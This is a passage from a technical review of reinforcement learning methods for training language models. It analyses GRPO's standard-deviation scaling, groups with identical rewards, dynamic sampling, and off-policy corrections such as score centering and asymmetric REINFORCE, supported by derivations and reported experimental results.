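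Okonkwo and colleagues offer a statistical interpretation of $\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate. Estimating it from $n$ samples gives a variance of about $1/(4n)$ whatever the success rate, except near 0 or 1. On this scale, equal differences are equally easy to detect, and GRPO pushes nearly every prompt with the same weight. This makes the scale convenient for tracking progress, but it does not explain why a developer should value equal differences on it equally.

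The strongest practical argument for scaling is that it helps the model learn hard problems, but this justifies only the extra weight on hard problems, not the matching extra weight on easy ones. The arcsine objective values raising the success rate from 90% to 91% as highly as raising it from 9% to 10%. A developer who cares mainly about hard problems would do better with $\log p$, while one who needs near-perfect reliability might want the extra weight on problems the model already usually solves.

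Treating scaling as part of the objective also affects where to apply a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without scaling, developers can subtract the penalty from the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that with scaling, subtracting it there changes the objective, because the division rescales the penalty too. The division would multiply the penalty by about 3.3 on a prompt with $p = 0.1$ and by about 2 on one with $p = 0.5$. They recommend computing the advantages from the checker's rewards alone and adding the penalty afterward.

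### Overconfident forecasts

When outcomes are random, scaling can change which answer to a prompt is best, whereas in the cases above it changes only how much each prompt counts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied models that forecast the probability of an event and receive as reward the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $f$ earns $q\log f + (1-q)\log(1-f)$ on average. This average is highest at $f = q$, so the reward favors honest forecasts.

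All forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Let $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviation of their rewards if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ if it does not. Scaling divides the rewards by $\sigma_1$ when the event happens and by $\sigma_0$ when it does not, which has the same effect as training with outcome probabilities proportional to $q/\sigma_1$ and $(1-q)/\sigma_0$.

Suppose the forecasts cluster around $f$ with a small spread $d$. Then $\log f$ varies by about $d/f$ and $\log(1-f)$ by about $d/(1-f)$. Substituting these for $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ gives the forecast $f^*$ toward which training pushes the model:

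$$\frac{f^*}{1-f^*} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.5, the target is correctly 0.7. But once the model forecasts 0.7, the target rises to 0.84, and when the model forecasts 0.84, the target rises to 0.93. The forecasts continue toward 1. For events with a true probability below 0.5, they move toward zero. The same formula holds if the reward is the negative squared error of the forecast.

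Without scaling, the expected update keeps its direction, so the target stays at $q$. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the difference in two experiments. The first used a minimal model with artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells, and the rewards came from real experiments.

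Calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that did not. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that fall on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Ranking, artificial | Ranking, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes |
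|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without scaling | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the artificial questions, training with GRPO led to forecasts of 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest probabilities available. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because an overconfident forecast usually stays on the right side of 50%. PPO used $\lambda = 1$, so errors in its critic could not bias the gradient. Varying the clipping limits made almost no difference on the artificial questions.

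In the gene experiment, GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO's model at the same late checkpoint as the other methods to see where it would settle. Stopping training earlier would probably have given a smaller calibration error.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. Scaling then divides each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, which can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Scaling made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right.

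### Reward scale and the optimizer

Developers might also divide by the standard deviation to keep updates at a manageable size, but their optimizer already does much of this. AdamW, the usual choice, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Each step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 100, so the step stays the same.

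Fontana and colleagues prove this invariance for GRPO and related methods when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model and the small constant that AdamW adds to its divisor is negligible. Under these conditions, a constant divisor shared by all prompts has no effect. Group scaling still matters because its divisor varies between prompts. Ge and colleagues add that AdamW does not fully cancel a shared divisor that changes during training.

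When the loss includes a penalty, the reward scale sets the balance between reward and penalty. The standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards is at most 0.5, so removing the division by it at least halves the reward term relative to the penalty. An experiment that removes the division but keeps the penalty coefficient therefore also tests a stronger penalty relative to the reward. The constant AdamW adds to its denominator is $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be large enough to matter when gradients are small.

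Fontana and colleagues also show that the loss reported during training is a poor measure of progress. They write ten GRPO-style methods as one formula with different token weights, importance ratios and penalties. On the first step after sampling, all importance ratios are 1. If the method divides by response length, each response contributes its advantage once, and the contributions sum to zero however well the model performs. If every token has the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO, the sum depends on whether the better responses are longer. The gradient is still informative in both cases.

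AdamW's running averages also weaken PPO-style clipping. When the importance ratios pass their limits and the reward gradient vanishes, the average of past gradients keeps moving the model in the same direction. Fontana and colleagues calculate that, with common settings, the first step after clipping is still about 92% as large as the last step before it, and the fifth is about two thirds as large.

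## When every response in a group gets the same reward

Dividing by the standard deviation changes a prompt's weight only if its responses earn different rewards. When all the rewards are the same, each equals the group average, so every relative advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the update. *ExTra* (2026) proves this for GRPO's clipped objective, where the only term left is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, if the objective includes one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirms it with 190 mathematics problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model got either all or none of 512 attempts right. When the model trained on these problems, the penalty dominated the updates.

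### How often groups are uniform

With rewards of 1 and 0 and independent responses, all $G$ responses are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The probability of a uniform group is therefore

$$u = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
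| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Calculating $u$ from a model's average success rate underestimates how many groups are uniform, because $u$ is a convex function of $p$ and prompts vary widely in difficulty. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that initially solved about a quarter of GSM8K. If every problem had a success rate of 0.25, 32% of groups of four would be uniform. In the run they logged, 69% were uniform, with 55% all wrong and 14% all correct.

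Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups on Big-Math would be uniform at $G=8$ and 17% at $G=64$. They count 11% of the problems as uniform at any group size, because the model solved them in none or all of 64 attempts. Some of these problems would probably produce a mixed group eventually, since a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

Training does not eliminate groups with identical rewards. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, found that the share of all-wrong groups fell only from about 45% to 35% while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics with groups of 16 responses. Meanwhile, all-correct groups become more common as a model masters its training problems.

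### A bias among mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study mixed groups, which contain at least one correct and one wrong answer. They show that the average reward in a mixed group is not $p$ but

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

For $p=0.1$ and $G=8$, the average reward across mixed groups is about 0.176. It is higher than $p$ because it excludes all-wrong groups, which have an average of zero. A mixed group of eight must have an average of at least 1/8, which is already above 0.1. For easy prompts, the average falls below $p$, to 0.824 at $p=0.9$. The error is zero at $p=0.5$ and small at moderate success rates such as $p=0.3$, where the average is 0.318.

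Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. The next table shows a test of the claim about hard prompts at $p=0.1$ and $G=8$, using their formulas for the average advantage of a correct or wrong answer in a mixed group. By symmetry, the result also applies to wrong answers to easy prompts.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
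|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| Group mean, mixed groups only | 0.788 | −0.168 |
| Group mean, all groups | 0.788 | −0.088 |
| Leave-one-out, all groups | 0.900 | −0.100 |

Correct answers get, on average, $(G-1)/G$ of their true advantage, here $7/8$, which is the usual effect of subtracting the group mean. Wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in uniform ones. A wrong answer lands in a mixed group 52% of the time, so its average penalty over all groups is also $7/8$ of the true value.

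Over all groups, the expected gradient with the group mean is therefore $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla_\theta\,p$, which has the right direction. Uniform groups contribute zero to this average, so the mixed groups must supply all of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gradient} \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{1-u}$$

The theorem is correct, but it does not show that GRPO neglects hard prompts. According to the latest version of the paper, the average error over all groups is zero. Any distortion must therefore come from how the training code replaces uniform groups, or from another step such as scaling.

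### Reweighting with past results

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy across batches and multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\bar r - C|}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. In groups that score below $C$, the exponent is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. In groups that score above $C$, the signs are reversed. Suppose $C=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and two of eight answers are correct. Without scaling by the standard deviation, the advantages change from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.96 and −0.19.

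With 0-or-1 rewards and fresh samples, HA-DW cannot change the expected direction of the update for a single prompt. If advantages depend only on rewards, and correct and wrong answers get average advantages of $a_1$ and $a_0$ over all groups, the expected update is $(a_1-a_0)\nabla_\theta\,p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. HA-DW therefore changes the noise and how much each prompt counts. With the settings above, an improvement at $p=0.1$ counts about 1.28 times as much as one at $p=0.5$, close to the factor of 1.25 from GRPO's scaling.

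HA-DW needs no extra responses, and it improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for every model and method tested. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the harder MATH problems, the smaller Qwen3 model gained 3.4 points.

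The history seems to account for only a small part of HA-DW's improvement. Replacing $C$ with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 kept most of the improvement, with the 4-billion-parameter model scoring between 47.8% and 48.1%. These results are consistent with a benefit from weighting prompts by difficulty, whether or not the original advantages were biased. HA-DW also has no effect on groups with identical rewards, because it multiplies advantages that are already zero.

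### Drawing a new prompt or trying again

If training code discards uniform groups, it can fill the gaps in the batch in two ways, which lead to different objectives.

The first is to draw new prompts until the batch contains enough mixed groups. A prompt then enters the batch in proportion to $1-u$, its chance of producing a mixed group. Multiplying this by the average gradient of a mixed group gives

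$$(1-u)\cdot\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{1-u} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

Hard prompts enter the batch less often but have a larger average gradient when they do. The two effects cancel, so every prompt keeps its relative weight. Okonkwo and colleagues prove the same for GRPO with scaling, whose objective is still the finite-group version of the arcsine objective.

The second way is to resample the same prompt until its group is mixed. Every prompt then appears equally often, and the factor $1/(1-u)$ remains. This factor gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The table shows the effect for groups of eight without scaling.

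| Success rate | Weight with new prompts | Weight with resampling | Responses per mixed group with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 1.76 | 14 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 12.9 | 104 |

When $p$ is close to zero, $1-u$ is about $Gp$, so resampling follows the gradient of $\log p$ instead of $p$. With GRPO's scaling, an improvement at $p=0.1$ counts 2.2 times as much as one at $p=0.5$, compared with 1.25 times without resampling. Resampling also uses much of its compute on prompts where $p$ is near 0 or 1.

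In a simulation, Bay and Yearick compared GRPO with a version they called DAPO, which resampled groups with uniform rewards. DAPO improved results on the hardest quarter of prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many responses, with the extra ones concentrated on very easy and very hard prompts. Some of the improvement on hard prompts probably came from the extra weight that resampling gives them.

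### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead draws new prompts, a method called dynamic sampling. Each step generates responses for a batch of prompts, keeps the groups whose rewards differ, and repeats with more prompts until the batch is full. Without this, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the model learns to answer more of them correctly every time, and the gradient becomes noisier.

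Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 16 responses per prompt, adding five changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and gave the largest gain, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. That gain may depend on the four earlier changes. With dynamic sampling, the model reached the same accuracy in fewer steps, and total training time changed little despite the extra responses. In a system that waits for every response before updating, the longest responses determine most of the generation time, so generating more responses adds little time.

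Okonkwo and colleagues report a smaller gain from more sampling. Over 300 updates, dynamic sampling generated 2.9 times as many responses as GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 times as many for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.7 and 1.6 points, respectively.

Both comparisons give dynamic sampling more responses per update. Uniform groups add nothing to the sum of gradients, so removing them from a given set of responses changes the length of the step but not its direction. A fair test would therefore give GRPO a batch as large as everything dynamic sampling generates, including the discarded groups. The filter is still useful in practice because it keeps the number of informative groups constant and avoids computing gradients for responses that cannot contribute.

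Other methods try to avoid generating uniform groups. GRESO, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes, uses past rewards to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. In the comparison by Okonkwo and colleagues, it generated 1.7 to 2.0 times as many responses as GRPO and gained about one point. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results. This greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and sped up early learning, but training leveled off at the same accuracy as without replay. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts sampling randomness based on a prompt's history, to get varied results from prompts that no longer give any signal. Methods that choose prompts by predicted difficulty also change the objective, because a prompt drawn twice as often counts twice as much.

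### A fixed reference level

Nie and colleagues keep groups with uniform rewards, but replace the group mean with a constant baseline of 0.5 and double the result. The advantage is then $2r-1$, which is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. Training therefore makes every sampled answer less likely in an all-wrong group and more likely in an all-correct group.

This baseline does not depend on the sampled response, so the expected update is $2\nabla_\theta\,p$. All-wrong groups contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla_\theta\,p$ of this, or about 24% of the total at $p=0.1$ and $G=8$. Nie and colleagues prove that this contribution points toward a higher chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts. But the total over all groups, including mixed and all-correct ones, still follows the gradient of the ordinary success rate. The fixed reference therefore gives the same expected direction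 as the group mean, usually with more noise. If the model has almost no chance of solving a prompt, the expected update is close to zero and the fixed reference adds only noise.

The experimental results look far more favorable than this analysis suggests. Nie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K for 200 steps with each method. They did seven runs per setting, except for the fixed reference at $G=8$, which had five. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the range across runs in parentheses. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

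| Group size | Group mean, with scaling | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4 (26.5–30.6) | 73.8 (64.6–90.1) |
| 8 | 81.7 (80.9–82.2) | 85.8 (82.6–93.6) |

With groups of four responses, the model trained with the group mean barely learned. The logged run averaged only four groups per update. If 69% of groups were uniform and groups were independent, more than half the updates would have had at most one mixed group. The fixed reference uses every group, which could matter a lot in a run this short with small batches.

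Part of the gain may also come from learning to finish answers in the required format, since the starting accuracy of 25.5% on grade-school problems is surprisingly low for a recent 9-billion-parameter model. Nie and colleagues also found that training with the fixed reference raised single-attempt accuracy by 11.9 points but raised the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. This suggests that the model mostly became better at producing solutions it could already find.

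Doubling the group size removed most of the fixed reference's lead, but it requires extra responses, which the fixed reference does not. Nie and colleagues did not compare the fixed reference with dynamic sampling. Their comparison changes the scaling as well as the baseline, because their group-mean method divides by the standard deviation even though they call it DrGRPO.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

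Another approach is to look for differences between the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues developed LENS, which penalizes a mistake more when the model was more confident in it. Instead of zero, a wrong response $y$ gets a reward of

$$-\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{D-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

where $D$ is one divided by the number of correct answers. They derive this by training the policy as if it were a reward model that must predict which answers are correct.

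Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, and the model gives two wrong answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. LENS gives them rewards of −1 and −0.11. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −0.44 and +0.44, so the update makes the less likely wrong answer *more* likely. This is meant to move the model away from its most likely mistake so that it explores alternatives, but the reward doesn't measure whether an alternative is closer to being right. Feng and colleagues report that LENS outperformed GRPO on MATH for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly on the harder problems. LENS requires almost no extra computation, but it no longer optimizes the success rate alone.

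RL-ZVP gives tokens in uniform groups an advantage based on the model's uncertainty when it wrote them. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) proposes a different token-level signal, meant to reflect how likely each token is to be correct. In an experiment that used only uniform groups for training, this signal beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. Both methods depend on how well their signals track correctness, because the checker gives every response in a uniform group the same reward.

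*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets new information from a larger model. When a small model answers a question correctly in fewer than half of its attempts, the training code writes up to two new prompts. One adds to the question a correct answer from a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a wrong answer from the small model, without labeling which is correct. The other lists the small model's wrong answers, labeled as wrong. The small model then generates a new group of responses to each prompt, so it still trains only on its own responses.

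Lee and colleagues compared this with GRPO on 16 tests of understanding images and text, letting both methods revisit hard questions. Average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 50.3% for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 59.2% to 62.0% for a 2-billion-parameter one, even though the test prompts contained no hints. However, the method also rewrites partly solved questions, so the gain does not come from all-wrong groups alone. The teacher and the additional groups require extra computation.

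## Baselines with stale samples and clipped updates

In arguing for baselines, we have so far assumed that the policy being trained generates its own samples. In current practice, a slightly different policy usually generates them. The average score is then no longer guaranteed to be zero, and a baseline can change the final policy.

### Two engines, several versions

Developers generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because computers round every sum, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The generating program often uses lower precision to save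 time, which makes the probabilities differ more.

The other cause is staleness. If training waits for every response in a batch, hardware sits idle until the longest one finishes. In one synchronous run that *DORA* analyzes, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average had 3,536, so about 88% of the generation capacity went unused. Asynchronous systems keep generating while the model trains, so some samples come from older versions of the policy. DORA runs several versions side by side and finishes each response with the version that started it. On 128 GPUs, this processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. Rewards rose about as fast as in the synchronous run, though somewhat more slowly when DORA allowed samples up to three versions old instead of one.

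### How clipping breaks shift invariance

Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the samples, which we call the sampler. Weighting each sample by its exact importance ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\mu$ restores the zero average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho\,\psi] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\psi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\psi] = 0$$

However, exact ratios can be very large. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so if each of 5,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 148. A few such responses can dominate a batch. Developers therefore replace $\rho$ with a limited version $f(\rho)$. Truncation caps the ratio, masking discards samples whose ratio is out of range, and clipping moves an out-of-range ratio to the nearest limit. With each method, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\rho)\,\psi]$ is generally not zero, so adding a constant $c$ to every reward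 changes the expected update by $c$ times that average.

If the two-answer policy from earlier had a success rate of 0.1 when the samples were drawn and has a success rate of 0.3 now, a correct answer has a ratio of 3 and a wrong one has a ratio of about 0.78. The table shows the expected update to $\theta$ with no baseline and a step size of 1.

| Weight on each sample | Average weighted score | Update, rewards 1 and 0 | Update, rewards 11 and 10 | Covariance |
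|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Truncated at 2 | −0.07 | 0.14 | −0.56 | 0.147 |
| Clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2 | −0.13 | 0.08 | −1.24 | 0.097 |
| Masked above 2 | −0.21 | 0 | −2.10 | 0.021 |
| No ratio | −0.20 | 0.07 | −1.93 | 0.09 |

With rewards of 11 and 10, every method except the exact ratio pushes the model toward the wrong answer on average, so more samples would not help. In the first section, the same offset only added noise.

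### Centering the reward or the score

Han and Hu propose estimating the quantity in the last column, the covariance between the reward and the weighted score:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(r,\ f(\rho)\,\psi\big)$$

The covariance equals the policy gradient when the ratios are exact or the two policies match, and adding a constant to the rewards never changes it. However, limiting the ratio shrinks the covariance to between 10% and 70% of the true gradient in the table, and with more than two answers, limiting can also change its direction.

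A covariance can be estimated by centering either of its arguments. The group-mean baseline centers the reward. Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, instead subtracts the average weighted score from each sample's weighted score.

If the ratio applies to whole responses, the group mean is enough. The average weighted score is then a single vector $m$ for the prompt, and subtracting it has no effect because the centered rewards sum to zero:

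$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,(f(\rho_i)\,\psi_i - m) = \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,f(\rho_i)\,\psi_i$$

This is convenient, since computing $m$ would require a sum over all possible responses.

Most training code, including PPO and GRPO, applies ratios token by token, and here the cancellation fails. Each token has its own average weighted score $\bar s(h_t)$, which depends on the text $h_t$ before it. Different responses pass through different texts, so these averages add up to a different vector for each response. Han and Hu prove that the group-mean estimate then contains an extra term,

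$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(r,\ \sum_t \bar s(h_t)\Big)$$

which vanishes for exact ratios but generally not for limited ones. Fortunately $\bar s(h_t)$ is a sum over the vocabulary only, so training code can compute it and subtract it. The result is unbiased for the token-level covariance with any constant baseline, even with one response per prompt.

Even exact token ratios do not give the true policy gradient, because they correct for the choice of each token but not for the preceding text, which is still distributed according to the old policy. Whole-response ratios correct for both but add the noise described above.

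After score centering, a constant baseline affects only the noise, as it does with fresh samples. Han and Hu recommend using the group mean alone with whole-response ratios. When token ratios are limited, they recommend score centering, with or without the group mean.

### Drift toward the sampler

Marek and Ryabinin arrived at score centering by asking why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small numerical differences, when a model can learn without trouble by imitating text from an entirely different model. With no ratios, the expected contribution of one token splits into two parts:

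$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[r\,\psi_t] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;\bar s + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(r, \psi_t)$$

They call the first part drift. It moves the model toward the sampler's probabilities, regardless of how good the chosen token was. Suppose rounding errors make the sampler write "so" 2 percentage points less often than the policy in training does. With an average reward of 0.5, the expected update makes "so" less likely by 0.01 per unit of step size. The word has no effect on the answer, so the covariance is zero and nothing opposes the drift. The process would converge if the sampler stayed fixed, but after the update the sampler receives the new parameters, with the same rounding errors, and the gap reopens.

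Group centering reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier algebra problem, the success rate was 30%, and finding the right substitution raised the chance of success to 90%. With a baseline of 0.3, the average advantage after the substitution is +0.6, so the policy drifts toward the sampler on every later token. After a sign error that leaves a 10% chance of success, the average advantage is −0.2, and the policy drifts away from the sampler on later tokens. A perfect value function would cancel both drifts, but it requires a critic.

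An experiment that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, supports this account. The researchers slightly perturbed the sampler's parameters. When they never updated the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When they refreshed it after every step, those rewards were the least stable and group-centered rewards were the most stable.

Storing the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary would be impractical for score centering, since 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the policy being trained. Runs took at most 1% longer than with other methods, and storing only 32 tokens per position worked as well as using the full vocabulary.

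The corrections were compared on one objective, REINFORCE with group-centered rewards. In one test, fixed random noise was added at three levels to the sampler of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With truncated ratios, training did not collapse at the smallest noise level, but it collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and about 40 at the largest. At the largest level, training remained stable only with score centering, either alone or combined with truncated or masked ratios.

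The larger test trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a quantized sampler, which stored numbers with fewer bits. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. Reducing the sampler's stored record of earlier tokens to 4 bits made uncorrected training collapse within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated ratios 51%. In the harshest setting, which used integer formats, score centering reached 30%, truncated ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

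The advantage is clear only where the mismatch is much worse than developers would normally accept. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made it severe because milder mismatches did not show a clear difference between the best methods within the training runs their budget allowed. They argue that small mismatches cause the same damage over longer runs. This is plausible, but these experiments do not test it.

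Staleness is also a different problem from rounding. When the sampler was updated only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked ratios, because on its own it measures the covariance under the old policy. PPO and DAPO, whose clipping was designed for ratios that arise as the policy moves, did not collapse with stale samples but did under quantization and added noise. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), a follow-up, finds that score centering learns well on mathematics with an ordinary dense model. It can degrade as samples get older, however, on Countdown and on mathematics with a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network for each token).

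### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use no ratios at all and treat the baseline as a control on what the model learns from old samples. For a policy with one parameter per response, the expected update to the parameter of response $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - b\big) - (V_\mu - b)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $V_\mu$ is the sampler's average reward. The first term is fixed as long as the sampler is. The second depends on how likely the response has become.

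If $b$ is below $V_\mu$, the second term pushes a response down more strongly as its probability rises, and the policy settles on a mixture. If $b$ equals $V_\mu$, the term vanishes and every parameter changes at a constant rate, so the probability of the response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$ approaches 1, barring ties. If $b$ is above $V_\mu$, the term changes sign and gives the largest boost to the response that is already most probable, so the outcome can depend on the starting policy.

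Suppose the sampler solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, solves it by a rare method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%, so $V_\mu = 0.4$. The formula for the limit gives these final policies.

| Baseline | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

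When the baseline $b$ is zero, the policy just imitates the correct samples. As $b$ increases, the policy stops using the rare method well before $b$ reaches the average reward.

The surviving response is at least correct when rewards are 0 or 1, but with graded rewards it may be mediocre, as in the early commitment described above for bandits. Arnal and colleagues proved that repeatedly training to convergence and then refreshing the sampler never lowers the expected reward if $b$ stays below $V_\mu$, but reaches the best response only if $b$ is below some lower threshold. They ran 40 rounds of 500 steps on a bandit with 100 arms and an initial average reward of 0.54. Any baseline at or above the average left the policy stuck on a single suboptimal arm. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just under the average, ended at lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less. Very low baselines avoid early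 commitment but slow down training.

They then trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on MATH, refreshing the sampler only every 250 steps. The baseline was the group average plus a shift. Among negative shifts, those closer to zero gave better training accuracy. With shifts of zero or above, training accuracy collapsed, and it collapsed sooner for larger shifts. In a repeat with Llama, all seven runs with the plain group average collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable. Rewards were 1 and −1, so the equivalent shift for rewards of 1 and 0 would be only −0.05.

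The theory does not fully explain the collapse. It predicts a loss of variety on each prompt, but the language models also lost accuracy on the training problems. Arnal and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to shared parameters, since a model that must answer many different prompts needs to retain varied behavior.

### Why the same pull can help or harm

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\psi]$ to the expected update, which is the gradient for imitating all of the sampler's responses, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes asymmetric REINFORCE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a penalty for departing from older responses.

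Score centering removes this same drift. The two recommendations are compatible because the samplers behave differently. Imitating a sampler that stays fixed for 250 steps limits how far the policy can go wrong. If the sampler is instead refreshed after each step, with the same rounding errors every time, imitating it makes the policy drift steadily. The Countdown experiment fits this reading, since rewards of 1 and 0 were the best choice for a fixed sampler and the worst for a moving one.

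An anchor is useful because negative advantages on old samples can keep pushing a response's probability down indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the objective improves without limit as the probability of any one penalized response goes to zero. With fresh samples, the penalties fade because the model rarely samples a response that has become unlikely, whereas training on a stale batch keeps penalizing it. A lower baseline weakens the penalties, but it also makes the model learn less from its mistakes.

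*ASymPO* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the group average. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but in the loss each one multiplies a log-probability under the current policy. If the training code has no record of the sampler's probabilities to use as a common reference, the positive and negative responses can drift onto different scales, so their contributions no longer balance.

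Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when an update on old samples would at least leave the best policy alone. Without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, this requires whole-response importance ratios. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ included in the reward, the group average can do the job instead. At the optimum, every response has the same penalized reward

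$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

so subtracting the average gives zero for each response, whichever policy sampled it. For two answers with rewards 1 and 0, a reference model that picks each half the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy is correct 88% of the time. Both answers then have a penalized reward of about 0.72. The argument assumes that the next state follows with certainty from the model's choice, which holds for writing text but not for an agent using an unpredictable tool.

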